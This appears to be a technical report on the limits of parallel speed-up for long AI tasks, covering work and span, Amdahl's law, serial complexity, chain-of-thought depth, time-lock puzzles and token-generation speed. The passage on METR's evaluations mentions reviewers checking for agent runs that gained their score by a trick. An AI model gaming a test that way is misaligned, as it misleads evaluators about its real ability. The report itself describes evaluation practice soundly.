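# How fast AI systems can complete long serial tasks

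## Work, dependency and the limit on parallel speed-up

AI systems now complete programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours. How soon a system can finish a long task depends partly on the amount of work and partly on how much of it must be done in order. Extra workers can share the work, but they can't shorten a sequence of steps that must be done one after another. In a large program, a long proof or a programme of research, such sequences may account for much of the time.

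A thousand people can solve 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems in an hour. They would finish a 1,000-hour repair of a large software system hardly sooner than one person would if every fix reveals the next fault, because nearly all of them would have nothing to work on until the current fix was in. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws this contrast to explain what METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts as a long task. METR treats the set of mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It also doesn't count a search for a few facts in a text of ten million words as a long task, since many people could each search part of the text. METR's typical long task is debugging in which each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

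Most of the workers discussed below are language models. A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that takes text as input and writes a continuation one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as running a piece of code, receives the result, and then outputs the next action. A step is one round of this loop, made up of the model's response and the action it triggers. With enough computers, a developer can start a thousand copies of an agent at once, but the copies can divide up a long job only where its parts don't depend on each other.

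### Work and span

Computer scientists worked out how dependencies limit parallel speed-up for processors, and the same arithmetic applies to any kind of worker. A job can be divided into parts of equal length, say an hour, with an arrow from each part to every part that cannot begin before it ends. The work, written T₁, is the time one worker would need to do all the parts. The span, written T∞, is the time along the longest chain of arrows, which is also the time the job would take with unlimited workers. *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, by Blumofe and Leiserson, calls the span the "critical-path length" and gives an example of a computation with 23 instructions whose longest chain has 10. This computation takes at least 10 time steps on any number of processors, so the speed-up can never exceed 23/10, or 2.3. The paper calls this ratio, T₁/T∞, the parallelism of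 the computation.

Suppose p workers share a job. In an hour they get through at most p hours of work, so they need at least T₁/p. They also have to go through the longest chain one part at a time, so they need at least T∞. Together:

Tₚ ≥ max(T₁/p, T∞)

An upper limit takes two assumptions: coordination is free, and nobody idles while a part is ready to start. Consider any hour of the job. If all p workers are busy, they dispose of p hours of work. If some worker is idle, then the others must have taken up every part that was ready, and the longest remaining chain gets an hour shorter. That can happen at most T∞ times before nothing remains. In the worst case it does happen T∞ times, with at least one hour of work done each time, which leaves no more than T₁ − T∞ for the hours when everybody is busy. Hence:

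Tₚ ≤ (T₁ − T∞)/p + T∞

Brent proved in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) that a schedule this good always exists. Blumofe and Leiserson give a slightly looser upper limit, T₁/p + T∞, on the time taken by any schedule that never leaves a worker idle while a part is ready. No schedule can take less time than T₁/p or T∞, so their sum is at most twice the best possible time.

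This holds even if the workers cannot see the whole plan in advance, as long as they know which parts are ready now. That matters for debugging, where the plan emerges during the work. Nobody knows the span of such a job until it is over, so Blumofe and Leiserson study computations after the fact.

For a job with 1,000 hours of work and a span of 50 hours, the limits come out as follows.

| Workers | At least (hours) | At most (hours) | Range if every worker is twice as fast (hours) |
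|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 145 | 50 to 72.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 97.5 | 25 to 48.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 59.5 | 25 to 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 51 | 25 to 25.5 |

Ten workers shorten the job a great deal, but adding 900 workers to a team of 100 saves at most nine hours. Doubling everyone's speed halves every figure in the table, whatever the team size. Extra workers start to help much less when the team size is around the job's parallelism, here 20, and well beyond that most of them spend most of their time waiting. Real teams take longer than the upper limit, because Brent's proof leaves out the time that processors spend communicating and fetching data, and people and agents also have to coordinate.

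### Amdahl's law

Nobody draws the full graph of arrows for a real project. A cruder rule needs only one number about the job. Let the job take one unit of time, and let f be the share of that time which some improvement accelerates, by a factor s. The accelerated share now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

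As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f). If half the job stays as slow as before, speeding up the other half can at most double the overall speed. If f is 90 per cent, the job can run at most ten times as fast.

The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, then an engineer at IBM, though his paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against machines built from many processors. He reported that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs managed data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. He therefore put the upper limit at five to seven times the sequential rate, which fits a sequential share of between a fifth and a seventh.

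Amdahl's law matches the upper limit on time given above exactly when the span is the part of the job that nobody can accelerate, so that 1 − f equals T∞/T₁, and s is the number of workers. In the 1,000-hour job, f is 0.95 and ten workers achieve a speed-up of 6.9, which gives the 145 hours in the table (1,000 divided by 6.9). The law describes the unlucky case in which everyone else stands idle while one worker completes the chain. When the divisible work can proceed alongside the chain, ten workers may finish in closer to 100 hours.

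Chip designers concluded that they should devote substantial resources to speeding up the chain. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, calculated that a program with f at 99 per cent runs only 91 times faster on 1,024 processor cores. They then supposed that a core three times as fast needs nine times the resources, and found that using one often still improves overall performance, because it shortens the period when the other cores have nothing to do. For a program with f at 97.5 per cent and a chip with room for 256 basic cores, the best design with identical cores gave a speed-up of 51, while one large core with many small ones gave 125. These results come from a simple model, which favours the design with one large core by assuming that code is either wholly sequential or wholly parallel. Still, the same reasoning would apply to a developer choosing between one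 fast, expensive run of a model and many cheap ones.

Faster workers are not always available. Hill and Marty (2017) recall in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that chip makers in the mid-2000s got diminishing returns from speeding up a single processor, so they began putting more processors on each chip. They estimate that the cores of 2017 were about 20 times slower than they would have been if performance had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003.

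In a well-known reply to Amdahl, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three physical simulations with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. For those shares, Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200. Gustafson's figures are higher because he let the problem grow with the machine. He argued that people who get a bigger machine run bigger problems, with finer grids or more time steps, which increases the divisible work but not the time for loading and start-up. He therefore compared the time of the parallel run with the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, the speed-up is s′ + (1 − s′)N, which rises almost in proportion to N.

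This is right about how much a machine can do in an hour, but Amdahl's version is the relevant one for how long a given task takes. A mathematician waiting for a proof does not get it any sooner because the same computers could be proving a thousand other theorems.

The law's more serious weakness is that f describes one way of doing a job, and people change how they do jobs. Adding 1,024 numbers from left to right takes a chain of 1,023 additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. Brent showed that something similar works for any arithmetic expression built from additions, multiplications and divisions. With n terms and enough processors, about 4 log₂ n time steps suffice, though the number of operations can grow up to tenfold. Rearranging the calculation this way shortens the span but adds work, which is worthwhile when processors would otherwise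 be idle.

Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, makes the same point about industry in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds, and no number of extra engineers could get this done in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". He thinks a field can absorb only so much research effort at any given moment, and that better tools raise this limit.

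Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and code is useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of a researcher's work, then even instantaneous coding could at most double both research output and the amount of code. Because the reported rise exceeds that limit, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that the proportions were not fixed, and that people used more code and reallocated their hours when code became easier to produce.

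Lines of code are a poor measure of work. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed change. Adjusting for even the top of that range would leave a threefold increase, so the case against fixed proportions probably holds. Kwa also estimates that coding agents alone have raised a researcher's output by about 2.5 times, but this depends on an economic model and assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, and others at METR disagree with it.

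### Why steps have to wait

An arrow in the graph shows that one part waits for another, but not why. The reason varies, and it determines what would shorten the wait.

Often a step needs something that an earlier step produces. In Blumofe and Leiserson's account, an instruction that uses a value cannot run before the instruction that computes it, and a thread that tries to use the value too early stalls. Similarly, nobody can test a program before it is written. Faster workers reduce the time a chain of such steps takes in proportion to their speed. Sometimes an agreement made beforehand removes the dependency. For example, if two programmers agree on a file format, one can write the program that produces the file while the other writes the program that reads it.

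In other cases, the materials are available but work must wait for a decision. Anthropic describes the research side of building a model as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. A laboratory cannot run its tenth experiment today only because it does not yet know which experiment that will be. With enough workers it could try every possibility at once, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If each decision has three options, covering six decisions in advance takes 729 parallel lines of work, and covering twelve takes more than half a million. Squaring the size of the workforce only doubles the number of decisions it can cover in advance. Trammell gives an extreme example in which a laboratory skips research and tests every possible model. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has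 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, and storing them all would take a device so large that light could not cross it within the age of the universe.

Good judgement helps more here than adding workers, because a worker who guesses right needs fewer rounds. METR says this is a large part of why agents tend to finish sooner than people. By its account, agents can often write code in one go that a person would reach by trial and error, and they need to look up fewer things.

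Some steps are physical processes, which faster workers can't speed up. Trammell's engineers, for example, have to rebuild part of the line and watch it run. Suppose that such processes take up 20 of the 50 hours in the example's longest chain. Doubling the workers' speed then reduces the span to 35 hours, rather than the 25 in the table, which assumes that every hour depends on the workers' speed. Infinitely fast workers would still need 20 hours. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, is like a physical process for the researcher. Much of it consists of calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish, so faster chips would shorten it but faster-thinking researchers would not.

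### Human time, runtime, steps and calendar time

Statements about how long AI systems work often conflate four quantities: the time a person would take, the time the system takes, the number of steps or tokens it uses, and the calendar time before anyone can use the result.

Human time is how long a skilled person takes to do the same task. METR mostly measures it by hiring professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and taking the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the human time of tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and METR states that it is not how long an agent can work on its own. Anthropic confused the two when it wrote about its model Claude Mythos Preview in *When AI builds itself* (2026). It said METR had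 found that the model "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but the 16 hours refers to how long skilled people would take to do the tasks.

Human time also corresponds to work, not span, since METR times one person doing the whole task. METR excludes tasks that are trivial to split, but it does not measure the longest chain of dependent steps in the rest, so a 16-hour task might have a span of 15 hours or of five.

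Runtime is the clock time an AI system takes from start to finish. METR does not publish exact runtimes, because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the agent's setup, but it says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The speed ratio, which is human time divided by runtime, depends on which people are timed as well as on the AI system. METR thinks its human times are probably too long because its contractors lack the background that someone in the job would have. An agent would look less fast compared with a person who already knew the project.

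The number of steps or tokens in a run does not determine how long it takes or how many steps must happen in sequence. METR sets separate limits on tokens and time for each run, and it needs both because the same number of tokens takes longer on slower equipment. For example, if a thousand agents each write a million tokens in parallel, they produce a billion tokens, but the wait is only as long as the slowest agent takes.

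Calendar time includes everything besides the agent's runtime, especially human review, and METR's evaluations show that it can be much longer than runtime. To test a model, METR runs an agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs are independent and in theory should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to set up access to the model and choose the software around it. Then the infrastructure breaks and runs need restarting, or a task turns out to be faulty. Afterwards, staff look for runs in which the agent may have gained its score by a trick, and several reviewers examine the suspicious ones before the analysis begins. An agent twice as fast would save METR perhaps half a day, and a little more on the restarts.

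## Problems that have no known parallel shortcut

A long chain of dependent steps may come from the method rather than the task, as the example of adding 1,024 numbers in pairs showed. Pairing also works on tasks that look far more sequential. Suppose a conjurer shuffles five cups 1,024 times, and we want to know where each cup ends up. Someone watching the cups has to follow every shuffle in order. But two successive shuffles have the same effect as one combined shuffle, which anyone can work out without knowing where the cups stood before. So 512 workers can each merge two neighbouring shuffles, 256 can merge the results, and after ten rounds a single shuffle remains.

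Many other problems have no known parallel shortcut. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and hardware needed to solve them, gives a reason to think that none exists, but not a proof.

### P, NC and the evaluation of circuits

In this theory, a problem is a question about inputs of any length, such as whether a given list of shuffles returns every cup to its place. The class P contains the problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve together in polylogarithmic time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives these standard definitions. For an input of a million items, log₂ n is about 20 and its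 square is about 400, so a method in NC might take a few hundred rounds, while going through the items one by one takes a million.

NC also requires that the number of processors grow only polynomially. Without that condition, a table could hold the answer to every possible input, and looking one up would take hardly any time. But five cups can be shuffled in 120 ways, so a table covering every sequence of 1,024 shuffles would need 120 to the power of 1,024 entries, a number with 2,130 digits.

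Everything in NC is also in P, because one processor can do in turn what polynomially many do at once. Most theorists believe that P also contains problems outside NC, mainly because of the P-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. A fast parallel method for just one P-complete problem would therefore provide one for every problem in P.

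The standard example is the circuit value problem: given a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and its input values, determine whether the last gate outputs 1 or 0. One processor can solve it by evaluating each gate after the gates that feed it. Many processors can evaluate a shallow circuit quickly by handling all the gates in a layer at once, but in a deep circuit the longest chain may include nearly every gate. Any computation of T operations can be written as a circuit of about T log T gates, so every problem in P can be translated into this one. A fast parallel method for evaluating every circuit would therefore speed up every polynomial-time program, but nobody has found one since Ladner described the problem in 1975.

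### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem parallel if it lies in a class named TC and inherently serial if it doesn't. TC is the same class as NC, but defined through circuits that also have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They classify cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering as inherently serial, though the evidence is stronger for some of these four than for others.

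The case that no parallel shortcut exists is firmest for cellular automata. In Rule 110, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if given a suitable first row, and for many such automata, predicting a later cell is P-complete. Extra processors still help. Computing the thousandth row takes about a million cell updates, but processors that update a whole row at once finish in 1,000 rounds. In the terms used earlier, the span is 1,000 and the parallelism is also about 1,000. But if P differs from NC, the number of rounds can't in general be reduced to a power of the logarithm of the number of rows.

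A similar argument applies to mechanics. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can act as logic gates. A fast parallel method for predicting where the balls end up would therefore also be a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits.

For mathematical questions, Liu and colleagues base their argument on the similarity between school word problems and circuits that do arithmetic. A word problem is a small graph of quantities in which each depends on others. Brent's method, described in the previous section, evaluates an arithmetic expression of n terms in about 4 log₂ n time steps, but it doesn't give a shortcut for circuits in general because each intermediate result in such an expression feeds only one later operation. If a calculation uses a result twice, the expression has to include that result twice, and 30 duplications in a row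 produce about a billion terms. Brent's method could then take up to 120 time steps, four times as many as the original chain of 30. Word problems of unlimited length could therefore be as hard as circuits, but the argument barely applies to ordinary ones, which take only a handful of calculations.

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about sequential decisions using a game built from circuits. The player is given a circuit with its inputs and a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. The first gate the player picks commits them to either the circuit or the chain, and they may pick one more gate from it on each later turn. If every gate picked outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest one, and otherwise it is zero. A good first move therefore depends on whether the circuit has gates deeper than k that output 1. A fast parallel rule for playing well could be run against chains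 of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at the same time, and the length at which it switched from the circuit to the chain would show roughly how deep the circuit's 1s reach. But Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. So if P differs from NC, then for any fraction, even a millionth, every fast parallel rule earns less than that fraction of the best possible reward in some version of the game.

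The game exists for the proof, and most decisions don't contain a hidden circuit. Liu and colleagues also point out that slow, serial training might discover a rule that then runs fast. They cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid body as a sign that the theorem's limit also appears in practice, though they concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. In that experiment, an eight-layer network did better than a four-layer one that was 16 times as wide.

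Two limits apply to the whole hypothesis, as its proponents acknowledge. Their results concern the worst case, so a parallel method may still handle most of the inputs that arise in practice. A parallel method may also compute an approximate answer that is good enough for practical use, even where it cannot compute the exact one. The circuit game shows that approximation does not always help, but a weather forecaster or an engineer can often ask a less detailed question.

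### Why written reasoning adds depth

The language models discussed here are mostly transformers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which processes all the input tokens at the same time. One pass through the stack produces one new token. Developers fix the number of layers before training, so a model with 96 layers performs 96 rounds of computation per pass, whether the input is a short sum or a long program.

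Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in 2023, and Li and colleagues build on their result. They assumed a fixed number of layers, a width that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, and numbers stored with about log n bits. Under these conditions, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. Tracking the cups by merging n shuffles in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. On a standard but unproven assumption, no constant-depth method exists, so no such transformer can track the cups in a single pass for every n. This matters little in practice for the cups, since ten rounds of merging could fit into 96 layers, and doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round. The limit is much more serious where the chain grows in proportion to the input, as it does in deep circuits.

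The proof also assumes that the model adds long lists of numbers exactly and rounds only at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after each addition. Li and colleagues proved bounds with rounding at every addition. If each number has a constant number of bits, a single pass is weaker still, and for long enough inputs it cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For numbers with about log n bits, they proved the TC⁰ limit only for fixed-point arithmetic and left open whether it holds for the floating-point arithmetic that models use.

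A model can get past the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so that pass can start from a result that took the full depth of the previous one. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens of reasoning can solve any problem that circuits with T gates can solve. In their construction, the model writes one token per gate. It looks up the values of the two gates that feed the current one, computes the current gate's output, and writes it down for later passes to use. With polynomially many tokens, such a transformer can solve every problem in P.

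Very short chains add almost no power. If every token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions, so a parallel machine can try them all and keep the consistent one. A chain of 100 tokens has more than 10³⁰, too many to try. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a chain whose length grows as the logarithm of the input length leaves the model within the limits for a single pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) similarly shows that, on the usual assumptions, a model with such a chain still can't determine in general whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points. It also shows that a chain that grows in proportion to the input makes the model more powerful on sequential problems.

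These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, with the plan of the circuit stored inside it. In their experiments, though, small transformers trained to write out intermediate results did well on a version of the cup problem. Those trained without intermediate results mostly had an accuracy of around 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five numbers. As a control, they gave some models the partial results as extra answers to learn from, but didn't let them write the results down and read them back. These models did worse than the ones that wrote, so the benefit doesn't come only from the additional training information.

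Written reasoning provides this depth but takes more time. For a model with 96 layers, Liu and colleagues calculate that writing 32,768 tokens takes 3,145,728 sequential layer computations. In training, the same model can process an existing text of that length in 96 sequential steps, because all the tokens are available from the start.

Diffusion models start from random noise and refine the whole output over many rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these rounds don't add up to serial depth. If one round lies within TC⁰, then so does everything the model can solve reliably, even with unlimited rounds. The proof uses an earlier result that the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Some fixed number of rounds is therefore enough to make the right answer more likely than not, however large the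 problem, and a fixed number of TC⁰ rounds is still within TC⁰. Consistent with this, they cite a finding that a diffusion model of text performed about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

The theorem assumes that the model is well trained and that the complexity of its output doesn't grow with the problem. A diffusion model that writes out longer reasoning for harder problems may not meet the second condition. The claim that diffusion models "are incapable of solving inherently serial problems" is therefore too strong if it covers every way of using them.

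### Time-lock puzzles

Cryptographers have tried to make use of serial computation. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed auction bid, so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed. They needed a computation that couldn't be divided among many machines. If one computer can break a cipher in ten years by trying every key, ten computers can share out the keys and break it in one.

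One proposed puzzle uses repeated squaring to lock a message. The puzzle's maker picks two large secret primes p and q and publishes their product n, a starting number a and a count t. The solver squares a, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, and so on for t squarings in all. The final remainder is a^(2^t) mod n, and it unlocks the message. To make the puzzle last T seconds, the maker estimates how many squarings the solver can do per second and sets t to that number times T.

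The maker doesn't have to wait, because powers of a modulo n repeat in a cycle whose length divides φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1), as long as a shares no factor with n. The maker can therefore replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by φ(n). For example, if p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and φ(n) = 60. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With a 600-digit modulus, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications, even if t is in the trillions.

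Anyone who can factor n can take the same shortcut, and computing φ(n) from n is provably as hard as factoring n. For everyone else, repeated squaring is an extreme case of the reuse that stops Brent's method from helping, since each result enters the next multiplication twice. But Rivest and colleagues claimed only that the process "seems to be" sequential. They knew of no obvious way to parallelise it to any large degree, though each squaring can be parallelised a little. Li and colleagues also tested their transformers on repeated squaring, but with a prime modulus. For a prime p, φ(p) is p − 1, so anyone could take the shortcut, and they acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions of the hardness assumption.

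In April 1999, Rivest published a puzzle of this type, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He set t at 79,685,186,856,218, or about 80 trillion squarings (ScienceBlogs, *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle*, 2019). According to a Boston Globe report summarised by MIT News, he expected the puzzle to take 35 years of continuous computation, with the solver switching to a faster computer every year.

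Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, puts the computation at three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. On Rivest's figure, Fabrot averaged nearly 780,000 squarings a second, using an ordinary Intel Core i7-6700 processor and a free arithmetic library. A collaboration called Cryptophage started about three years after Fabrot and finished on 10 May, 25 days after him. It ran a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular job, and took two months, averaging about 15 million squarings a second.

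Neither solution avoided doing the squarings in sequence. Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted. According to Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles*, he had expected computers to double in speed about six times by 2034, and his estimate was off by a factor of ten. So even when the number of serial steps is known exactly, the time they will take is very hard to forecast. His next puzzle, which he expects to last at least 15 years, requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35. At Cryptophage's speed it would take some 150 years, so solving it in 15 would require an average squaring speed about ten times as high.

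### Programs, proofs and research

These results are hard to apply to the long tasks in the rest of this report. A problem in complexity theory has a defined input, a defined answer and instances of every size. Nobody has defined "write a compiler" or "find out why this model fails" in that way, so these tasks can't be classified as P-complete. Even if such a class of tasks were proved to be inherently serial, we still wouldn't know the span of any one project.

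Some of the work fits the theory. Running a program or simulating a physical system can be a long chain of operations in which each needs the previous result. Formal proofs fit it badly. Many people can check a written proof at once, because each line relies on what the earlier lines state, not on anyone having checked them. Finding a proof is partly a search among possibilities, which extra workers can divide up as they would the possible keys to a cipher, unless each failed attempt is needed to choose the next one. For problems harder than those in P, Liu and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be the total amount of computation, not its serial depth.

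The theorems about transformers carry over better because they describe the model rather than the task. When a task contains a long chain of dependent calculations, a model can't in general compress the chain into one pass, and widening the model without adding layers doesn't help unless the width grows exponentially. The model has to write out the intermediate steps or hand the calculation to a tool, such as a program that it runs. In principle, a model that writes enough steps can solve any problem in P, so the theorems imply that long serial tasks take time but give no reason to think that language models can't do them.

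Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, describes a more specific problem for coding agents. An agent at a computer terminal often receives only the changes to a system, not its full state, so it has to work out the current state from a long history. Keiblinger conjectures that a transformer will fail to do this once the history exceeds some length, which depends on the number of layers. He tested this with programs in which each instruction determines whether later ones run. Transformers failed as the programs grew longer, while a one-layer network of an older type that reads its input strictly in order handled much longer ones.

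Those are artificial tasks, and the claim about software engineering remains a conjecture. Keiblinger accepts that an agent can keep written notes, but argues that it must still take in the long history correctly when it acts. An agent can often avoid this by checking the current state of the project. One command lists the current files, however many changes came before, and rerunning the tests shows which faults remain.

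## How fast a single model can generate text

Most leading language models generate roughly 50 to 150 tokens per second, and a few special services advertise 750 or more. Developers once considered ten tokens per second, about the speed at which people read, fast enough. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, that standard is obsolete because models now reason at length and agents call them repeatedly. Moving data from memory to processor and from chip to chip limits generation speed much more than arithmetic does.

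### Reading the weights for every token

A transformer generates one token per pass. Each pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks one, which the next pass takes as input. After "the capital of", the software might pick "France" or "Peru", and the model can't start on the word after that until the choice is made. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore normally takes 1,000 passes in a row. A prompt is much quicker to process because a single pass can handle many of its tokens.

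A pass is slow because the model is large. Most models run on GPUs, chips first developed for graphics. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 GB of main memory, but only about 50 MB of fast memory close to its processing cores. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set in training, also called weights) takes up 70 GB at one byte each. The chip loads a piece of a layer into fast memory, does the multiplications, and overwrites that piece with the next. By the end of the pass, the first layer's weights are no longer in fast memory, so the chip has to load them again for the next token.

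An H100 can read at most about 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, which gives a simple bound:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token = 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48

Chips don't sustain their peak rate of reading memory. The full paper *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes 75 per cent of it, which would leave about 36 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes little time. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion operations in all, and an H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second at this precision. The operations therefore take 0.07 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds even at the peak rate, so the cores are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

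### Serving many users with each read

Operators use the idle cores by serving a batch of users together. The chip loads each piece of the model once and applies it to every user's text before moving on. In Erdil's simplest equation, a pass takes as long as the slower of the two activities:

time per pass = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of users in the batch and C the operations per second. Reading the parameters from memory and doing the arithmetic take the same time when b = pC/(2B), which is about 300 for an H100. Up to that point, adding a user doesn't slow down generation for the others. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $12 with one user and about 4 cents with 300. Beyond 300, adding users slows down generation for everyone and doesn't make tokens any cheaper.

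Batching makes tokens cheaper but doesn't speed up any user's text. It also works less well on long tasks, because generating each token requires reading stored data about every earlier token in the conversation, and users can't share this data as they share the weights. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 has 244 GB of weights and stores about 360 KB for each earlier token. After 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 GB of stored data per user for every new token. With more than about seven such users, reading this data takes longer than reading the weights, and it alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the data to about 60 KB per token, which makes long texts roughly six times cheaper to generate at low speeds. An agent that has worked for hours has a long history, so its tokens tend to be expensive.

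### Adding chips

An operator can generate a single user's text faster by splitting every layer among several chips, so that each chip reads only its own share. With 16 chips, reading the 70 GB takes 1.3 milliseconds instead of 21. But after each multiplication, every chip holds only part of the result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the next multiplication can begin. A standard transformer has four of these multiplications in a row in each layer, so with 80 layers the chips have to combine results 320 times per token.

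The chips send each other small messages while generating text. In an example from the University of Maryland's *Beyond NCCL*, they exchange 256 KiB at a time, compared with 620 MiB when processing a prompt. The fixed delay of each exchange therefore matters much more than how much data the network can carry per second. Epoch AI reports that one common protocol takes 30 microseconds to combine even a single byte across eight GPUs.

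A first version of Erdil's equations shows how this limits the speed. He supposes that passing a message from one chip to the next takes one microsecond. Since the chips divide each matrix in both directions, like a grid, about √N of N chips take part in each exchange, which lasts 2(√N − 1) microseconds. For the 70 GB model with 80 layers, the time per token is then:

20.9 ms/N + 320 × 2(√N − 1) µs

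| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Combining results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 0 | 48 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 171 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 310 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 208 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 103 |

With more than about 16 chips, the model gets slower, because every extra chip makes each of the 320 exchanges take longer. Brent's schedules leave out communication, so they never get worse with extra workers.

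Erdil's full calculation includes four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and fixed delays. He takes the delays from Nvidia's software, which needs at least 6.8 microseconds per exchange, plus about 4 microseconds to launch each multiplication. For Llama 3 70B, a model of the size in the table, the calculation gives a maximum of 189 tokens per second on 24 GPUs, including the gain from speculative decoding (explained below). For Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly six times as large, the maximum is 122 tokens per second on 48 GPUs.

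### What speed costs, and how it scales

Few customers would pay for the maximum speed. Erdil estimates that an efficient service would run Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens per second for $1.31 per million tokens, with eight GPUs serving 58 users. At the maximum of 122 tokens per second, 48 GPUs serve one user. At $2 an hour for each GPU, that comes to about $219 per million tokens, or 167 times the price for twice the speed. Running slightly below the maximum should be much cheaper. In *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides on the limits of current hardware, Sankaralingam, an engineer at Nvidia, estimates that a system can become five to seven times as efficient if users accept a speed 5 to 10 per cent lower.

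If exchanges between chips had no fixed delay, extra speed would cost far less. Eight times as many chips could generate text four times as fast at only twice the cost per token, and an operator could repeat this step indefinitely.

For large models, Erdil's first equation also gives a simple formula for the shortest possible time per token:

time ≈ 3 × (nt)^(2/3) × (M/B)^(1/3)

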